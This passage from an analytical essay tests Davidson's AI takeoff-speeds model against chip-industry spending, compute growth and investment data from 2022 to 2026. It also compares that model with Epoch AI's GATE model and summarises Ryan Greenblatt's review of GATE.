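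It is fair to compare the industry's spending with this rate even before wake-up. Davidson meant the rate for the years after wake-up, but he expected world spending on compute to grow nearly as fast beforehand, and the website's version of the model uses 19% plus economic growth in both periods.

TSMC's physical output grew even less than its revenue. It shipped about 15 million wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut, counted at a standard size) in 2022, 12 million in 2023 and 15 million in 2025. Revenue rose by 61% from 2022 to 2025 as customers bought more advanced wafers, which cost more and hold more computing power, and TSMC raised its prices.

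### Computing capacity

Spending matters in the model only for the computation it buys, which Epoch AI has measured more directly. It converts each company's chip sales into "H100-equivalents" by comparing the chips' peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI, with that of Nvidia's H100. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the capacity of newly sold chips had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold.

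Signs of a further slowdown were not statistically significant and may have reflected a pause between products. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026, but they have since shipped. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of Google's chips shipped through its supplier Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

The total stock of AI computing power has grown faster than sales, at 3.3 times a year since 2022, because it still reflects the surge in 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, growth in the stock will slow towards the same rate. The model includes this lag, which Davidson noted makes takeoff slightly slower. He also noted that production and stock grow at the same rate only when that rate is steady.

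In Davidson's figures, spending grows 22% a year and FLOP per dollar improves about 25% a year. These add up to 47%, so the world's computing capacity would grow by a factor of 1.6 each year and double every 18 months. AI capacity has been doubling every nine months.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* page gives most of its estimates an uncertainty range of about 1.5 times in either direction. The Nvidia figures are the most certain and Amazon's the least. Peak speed overstates what chips achieve in practice. The database also counts chips on delivery, before they are installed, so a shortage of power or finished buildings could leave some idle for months and the trend would not show it.

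### Why AI could grow so much faster than the chip industry

AI chips were a tiny part of the industry in 2022, when Nvidia's data-centre revenue equalled less than 3% of world semiconductor sales. By 2025 it equalled about 24%. It grew by $179 billion over those years, while world semiconductor sales grew by $218 billion. The two figures are not fully comparable, because Nvidia's revenue includes cables, complete servers and memory that it buys from other companies. Still, AI clearly accounts for most of the industry's growth, and the rest of the market barely grew.

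The same shift appears in the accounts of the chip manufacturer TSMC, where high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, rose from 41% of revenue in 2022 to 58% in 2025. Revenue from this category more than doubled in dollars, while the rest of TSMC's revenue grew by about 15%. Davidson was right to suspect that AI chips were displacing others on existing production lines, but he underestimated how much growth this could support.

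AI chips can't displace other chips indefinitely. Once they occupy most of the leading production lines, their output can grow only as fast as the lines themselves, and the 22% becomes the relevant figure. Nvidia's sales can't double many more times in an industry with revenue of $792 billion unless that industry also grows much faster.

High prices, which the model leaves out, could also have inflated AI spending. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, costs about $6,400 to make, while Jensen Huang, then the company's chief executive, said in March 2024 that it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. Demand has been strong enough to keep prices up. Sevilla, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

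But a high price adds to growth in spending only while it is rising, and the evidence suggests that prices fell for most of the period, so most of the extra money bought extra chips. Epoch AI puts the average price of an H100 or its successor, the H200, at about $31,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. Nvidia's revenue rose 65% in the year to January 2026, while the cost of what it sold rose 91%, so its profit margin shrank. Between 2024 and autumn 2026, its data-centre revenue grew by a factor of about 1.9 a year, while new capacity grew by a factor of 2.5. This implies that each dollar bought about 1.35 times as much computation every year, slightly better than the trend Davidson started from.

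### Has chip production scaled up?

When John Crox updated the model in early 2025, he kept its assumption about growth in world chip spending. He explained that the AI boom had "not yet resulted in a meaningful scale-up of semiconductor production", though he expected it to. He modelled all the faster growth in training compute as faster growth in the share of the world's chips used for AI training.

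The data for 2023 and 2024 support him. TSMC cut its capital spending in 2023 and held it there in 2024, and its wafer shipments stayed well below their 2022 level, even though Nvidia's sales were already rising fast. This began to change within months of his writing. TSMC's capital spending rose by 37% in 2025, and in January 2026 the company said it would spend $52–56 billion that year, at least a quarter more than in 2025. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter of 2026, according to secwatch.observer. These figures mainly indicate future expansion. A chip factory takes two to five years to build, so much of the capacity that TSMC began paying for in 2025 will not produce chips until 2027 or later.

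Crox also tested how much faster expansion would matter. Raising the growth of chip spending after wake-up from 19% to 40% a year made takeoff happen only about four months sooner in his central scenario. (Both rates are for chip spending as a fraction of world output.)

Over three years, the higher rate leaves the world with nearly twice as many chips. The small effect of those extra chips is less surprising given that effective compute in Crox's version doubles every three months or a little longer. It grows about 12-fold a year, mostly because algorithms improve and the biggest runs get larger shares. Under the original settings, where effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, the same extra chips would equal around eight months of growth.

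## Have investors woken up in the model's sense?

Some investors have woken up in this sense. Companies that buy AI chips sped up their spending in 2023, and companies that manufacture chips followed in 2025. In Davidson's model, they all speed up at the same time, once AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. Under the model's original settings, the AI systems of 2025 were far from that threshold.

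### What the trigger is worth in dollars

When Davidson wrote, the world economy produced about $100 trillion a year, and roughly half of that went to workers. Six per cent of the workers' share is $3 trillion, or about $3.5 trillion at 2025 output. According to a footnote in Open Philanthropy's summary, this method can err in either direction. The estimate could be too high because many tasks include physical work that AI would not take over, or too low because cheap AI would probably produce more than the people it replaced.

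A second method gives a higher figure. If AI takes over a fraction x of all tasks and workers move to the rest, output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). For 6% of tasks, that is a gain of 6.4%, or about $7.5 trillion a year at 2025 output. *Takeoff speeds report* says that, in a similar calculation, accounting for physical work might halve the result and accounting for better performance might double it. Applying those adjustments here gives a range of roughly $4 trillion to $15 trillion.

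AI companies earn far less than any of these amounts. OpenAI and Anthropic each take in tens of billions of dollars a year, and their combined revenue is a few per cent of $3 trillion. Davidson made the same kind of comparison when estimates of the AI market ran from $10 billion to $100 billion, and took it to suggest that AI could readily automate less than 1% of tasks.

But revenue is a weak check. The trigger counts work that firms could profitably hand to AI within a year, even if none has started. Sellers also collect only part of what their systems are worth. Davidson estimated that renting enough computation to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour, and expected the price to fall. If competition keeps prices close to that cost, most of the savings from replacing a well-paid professional go to the employer and its customers. Revenue can also overstate automation, since some customers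 buy AI for tasks that nobody was previously paid to do.

### The trigger measured in compute

The trigger in the simulation is an amount of effective compute, and revenue plays no part. Davidson's requirements are 10^32 effective FLOP for 20% of tasks and 10^36 for all of them. The model's code divides the gap between them into seven equal steps on a logarithmic scale, each a factor of about 3.7. It uses steps of the same size below 20%, putting 10% of tasks one and a half steps down and 5% two and a half steps down. Interpolating between those two points puts the 6% trigger at about 5 × 10^30 effective FLOP.

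If algorithms became three times as efficient each year after 2022, Grok 4's 2025 training run was worth about 1.4 × 10^28 effective FLOP, short by a factor of roughly 360. At Crox's growth rate of 12-fold a year, the largest run would make up the difference around the end of 2027, but only if developers start increasing the size of their runs again.

Crox's lower requirement for full automation reverses the answer by moving the 6% trigger down to about 10^27, which is also his rough estimate for o1, the reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024. Changing this one guess therefore moves the trigger from a level AI has not reached to one it passed two years ago.

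The spacing of the steps also affects when investors wake up. Raising the requirement for the hardest tasks from 10^36 to 10^39 effective FLOP, while leaving the requirement for 20% of tasks alone, makes each step a factor of ten and lowers the 6% trigger to about 5 × 10^29. Investors in the model then wake up about two and a half years earlier, for no obvious real-world reason. Davidson suspected that the distance from 1% to 20% was at least as large as the distance from 20% to 100%, but the code makes it only about half as large.

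### Which kinds of spending have sped up

Growth rates are a limited test of whether investors have woken up, because Davidson expected two of the four inputs to grow almost as fast before wake-up as after it.

| Input | Growth before wake-up | Growth after wake-up | What happened, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars on the largest run | about 2.1 times a year | 2.6 times a year | about 3.3 times a year from PaLM to Grok 4 |
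| World spending on compute | close to 22% | 22% | 11% for all chips, 33% for capital spending at four cloud companies |
| Hardware research | 4–5% | 17% | progress in chips fits either rate |
| Software research | about 20% | 25% | 44–88%, inferred from progress in algorithms |

Training budgets pass the test over the whole period. The record training cost rose nearly fiftyfold from PaLM to Grok 4, compared with about 23-fold at the post-wake-up growth rate. But most of the excess came from the early jump to GPT-4, and the record has not risen since Grok 4.

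The evidence on world compute spending is mixed. The large cloud companies easily exceeded the 22% pace, but the chip industry, which is the better guide, reached it only in 2025.

#### Hardware research

Hardware research should be the clearest test, because in the model its growth rate roughly quadruples when investors wake up. Nvidia's and ASML's research budgets were already growing that fast before 2022, when by Davidson's account nobody had woken up, so continued growth at that rate would not be evidence of a wake-up. A jump in TSMC's research budget, which had been growing slowly, would be stronger evidence.

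The answer also depends on which research is counted. Davidson used a total of $80 billion for the semiconductor industry. Nvidia spent about $4 billion on research in 2021, so doubling its budget would raise that total by only 5%. He also considered a broader category, computing and electronics, at about $400 billion, and a narrower one, research aimed at AI chips, at perhaps a few billion. He thought the narrower category was probably more relevant over short periods, when designers can adapt existing manufacturing processes to AI. Spending on AI chip research could multiply several times with little effect on the industry's total.

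Chip improvements don't show whether investors have woken up, because hardware progress in the model responds slowly to larger research budgets. If cumulative research spending keeps growing at 5% a year, each dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation as it did the year before. If annual budgets had switched to 17% growth at the start of 2023, cumulative spending would have been growing at about 7% three years later, which gives a factor of 1.44. Nvidia's sales and Epoch's capacity estimates imply a factor of about 1.35, but this estimate is too uncertain to distinguish between the two cases.

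#### Software research

Algorithms have improved much faster than Davidson expected, which suggests that software research has expanded quickly too. At the returns to research he assumed, research inputs must grow 2.4-fold each year for algorithms to improve threefold, and Crox used that 2.4 figure when he updated the model. This is an instantaneous growth rate of 88%, more than three times the rate Davidson assumed after investors wake up.

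Growth that fast is hard to believe if the input is people. Davidson worked from a rough figure of 20,000 high-quality software researchers. At 88% a year, that number would reach about 280,000 after three years, compared with 42,000 at his rate of 25%.

Higher returns to research could explain part of the difference. Davidson's data on image recognition implied 2.5 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of research, but he halved this because he expected progress towards general AI to be slower. Using the original 2.5 reduces the required growth to 44% a year, which would increase the number of researchers from 20,000 to about 75,000. More computation could explain the rest, because it lets the same researchers run more experiments. OpenAI's projected spending on research and training compute rose by about 80% in 2025.

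Pay is a poor substitute for either measure. Davidson was forecasting quality-adjusted research effort, and a bidding war that doubled every researcher's salary would double the wage bill without increasing that effort.

### Do companies act as if AI will be worth trillions?

Davidson expected impressive demonstrations to convince governments, militaries and technology companies of AI's importance well before AI earned trillions of dollars. In 2022 governments, chip manufacturers and investors already called AI strategically important, but he argued that their actions showed they still greatly underestimated it. He expected that after wake-up, investment would rise as fast as possible until it reached trillions of dollars a year.

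The cloud companies are partway to meeting that standard. AI accounts for about $580 billion of the four largest companies' capital spending in 2026, based on a rough estimate that it makes up 80% of the total. If they keep spending that much every year, AI will eventually have to bring in at least as much, plus the cost of electricity and staff. If sellers keep a fifth of the value their systems create, a share chosen only for illustration, AI would have to create about $2.9 trillion of value a year for the companies to break even. That is almost exactly the value of the 6% trigger.

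So the spending makes sense for a company that expects AI to reach the trigger, even if it doesn't expect AI to be worth tens of trillions of dollars. It would also make sense for a company that saw a one-in-five chance of AI being worth $15 trillion a year and otherwise expected it to be worth very little. Spending totals don't show which of these a company believes.

How the companies pay for their spending is stronger evidence of conviction. Three of the four recently spent more cash than they brought in, and Alphabet has committed to years of further purchases. A company that wanted only to keep up with this year's demand would have little reason to do either.

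Chip manufacturers were more cautious, at least until TSMC raised its capital spending in 2025. Its caution was reasonable, because a new factory loses money if demand has fallen by the time it opens. But the model's 22% depends on manufacturers building as fast as they can. Nearly all the spending counted here is corporate, and little comes from governments and militaries.

Critics call the boom a bubble and describe some of its financing as circular, because chip suppliers invest in AI companies that then buy their chips. These sales can partly reflect the supplier's own money, so they are weaker evidence that outside investors have woken up. The spending also depends on borrowing, which makes it easier to interrupt. However, Sevilla finds that demand is outrunning capacity, which one would not expect if companies were building data centres that nobody needed.

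The model cannot represent a bubble. Its investors accelerate their spending only after AI becomes capable enough, so they are never too optimistic and never cut back later. If Davidson's original compute requirements are right, real investors accelerated theirs before AI reached that threshold. Developers can train on the chips already bought even if the buyers lose money, so a crash would affect the model's forecasts mainly by slowing later purchases.

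### When the model expected wake-up

*Monte Carlo analysis*, a results page on the model's website, gives the range of dates across the simulations. Dates are in decimal years (2026.6 is August 2026). Each column is ranked separately, so a row does not describe a single simulated future.

| Percentile | Wake-up | AI could automate 20% of tasks | AI could automate all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2024.0 | 2024.8 | 2025.7 |
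| 10th | 2026.6 | 2027.7 | 2029.6 |
| 20th | 2028.7 | 2030.0 | 2032.7 |
| 50th | 2036.6 | 2038.3 | 2043.3 |
| 80th | 2055.3 | 2058.8 | 2070.3 |

Fewer than one simulation in ten had reached wake-up by the end of 2025, partly because Davidson ruled out some early dates in advance. Whenever a set of inputs implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI and chip research, the program drew new inputs.

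The website's default run has a somewhat earlier timeline than the median simulation. Alexander puts its wake-up around 2034, and Crox puts its 20% automation in 2036. In Crox's updated scenario, most of society wakes up in 2026, and large sums go into chips, energy and AI companies. He tied the industry's wake-up to AI's ability to do 20% of AI research tasks, so his date and the model's refer to different events.

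The budget for the largest training run made its biggest jump first, then spending by chip buyers sped up, and spending by manufacturers sped up last. No single date therefore marks when investors woke up. Davidson expected different kinds of AI spending to speed up together, which did not happen in the first two years of the boom.

Giving each kind of spending its own trigger would match the record better, but it would make the model harder to use, because Davidson had little evidence for one threshold and would have needed four. A gradual response, with growth rates rising steadily as AI takes on more tasks, might be simpler. Neither change would account for investors who act on what they expect AI to do in five years.

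### Would it pay to invest?

Answering questions about the report, Davidson accepted that leaving out firms' profit incentives was a significant weakness. Takeoff could be slower than he forecast, for example, if AI companies captured so little of the value they create that they could not raise money for training runs costing much more than $5 billion, even after many important actors had woken up.

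Nobody has yet tested that limit, since the most expensive known run cost about a tenth as much. Investors have paid for clusters that cost more than $5 billion, but unlike a training run, a cluster can be resold or used to serve customers. At the ratios of run cost to hardware cost for Grok 4 and GPT-4, a $5 billion run would need hardware worth $70–100 billion, which is comparable to Alphabet's entire capital spending of $91 billion in 2025.

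Epoch AI later built a model in which investment follows from expected returns. *GATE* (2025) describes an economy run by an imaginary planner, who decides each year how much to consume and how much to invest. The planner can invest in chips, chip factories and data centres, in hardware and software research, or in ordinary capital such as machinery. The planner tries to maximise people's total consumption over time, giving later consumption less weight. Investing more in AI leaves less to consume now, but it automates more work and raises output later, and the planner can reinvest some of the gain.

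GATE has no wake-up, because its planner knows from the start how much automation each amount of compute will bring. An adjustment cost keeps investment from jumping at once by making capacity more expensive to add the faster the planner adds it. This cost plays roughly the same role as Davidson's 22%. Spending depends on the settings, which users can change on a website, so GATE produces a range of paths instead of one forecast.

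GATE has two optional additions that make its planner more like real investors, and both would normally reduce spending. The first makes the planner unsure how much compute automation needs, with beliefs that change as results come in. This gradual updating is the closest GATE comes to investors waking up. The second makes the planner undervalue research, as a company does when its rivals can copy its discoveries.

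Neither addition resolves Davidson's worry about $5 billion runs. A planner counts every benefit to society, while an AI company counts only what customers pay it. Epoch chose a planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies compete, but competition determines how much of the value they keep. GATE's basic version is therefore a better guide to how much investment would be worthwhile for society than to how much companies will spend.

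GATE also keeps one of the largest uncertainties in Davidson's model, the amount of compute needed for full automation. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) groups the two models together because both estimate this amount with the Bio Anchors method, then add the effect of AI speeding up its own development. A planner who invests based on that estimate will spend too much or too little if it is wrong.

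Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reviewed GATE for Epoch AI in *Comments from Ryan*, after spending about three hours on the paper and skimming parts of it. He said it seemed to improve on earlier models in how it handled AI revenue and its reinvestment in chip factories. His main objection was that, as far as he could tell, GATE in effect left out the possibility that AI could work faster or better than any human. He called the assumptions responsible "fatal". He was also unsure how it handled diminishing returns to software research, or whether AI could speed up the building of chip factories.

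These objections apply to investment as well as to the speed of takeoff. If AI could speed up factory construction, the adjustment cost would fall and the planner would invest sooner. Greenblatt also noted that GATE does not seem to allocate any compute to research experiments, which he thought used more compute than either training or useful work for customers. OpenAI's 2024 accounts partly support this, since final training runs took less than a tenth of its research and training compute. When Greenblatt ran the model on the website, even its 95th-percentile scenario was much slower than the takeoff he considered most likely.
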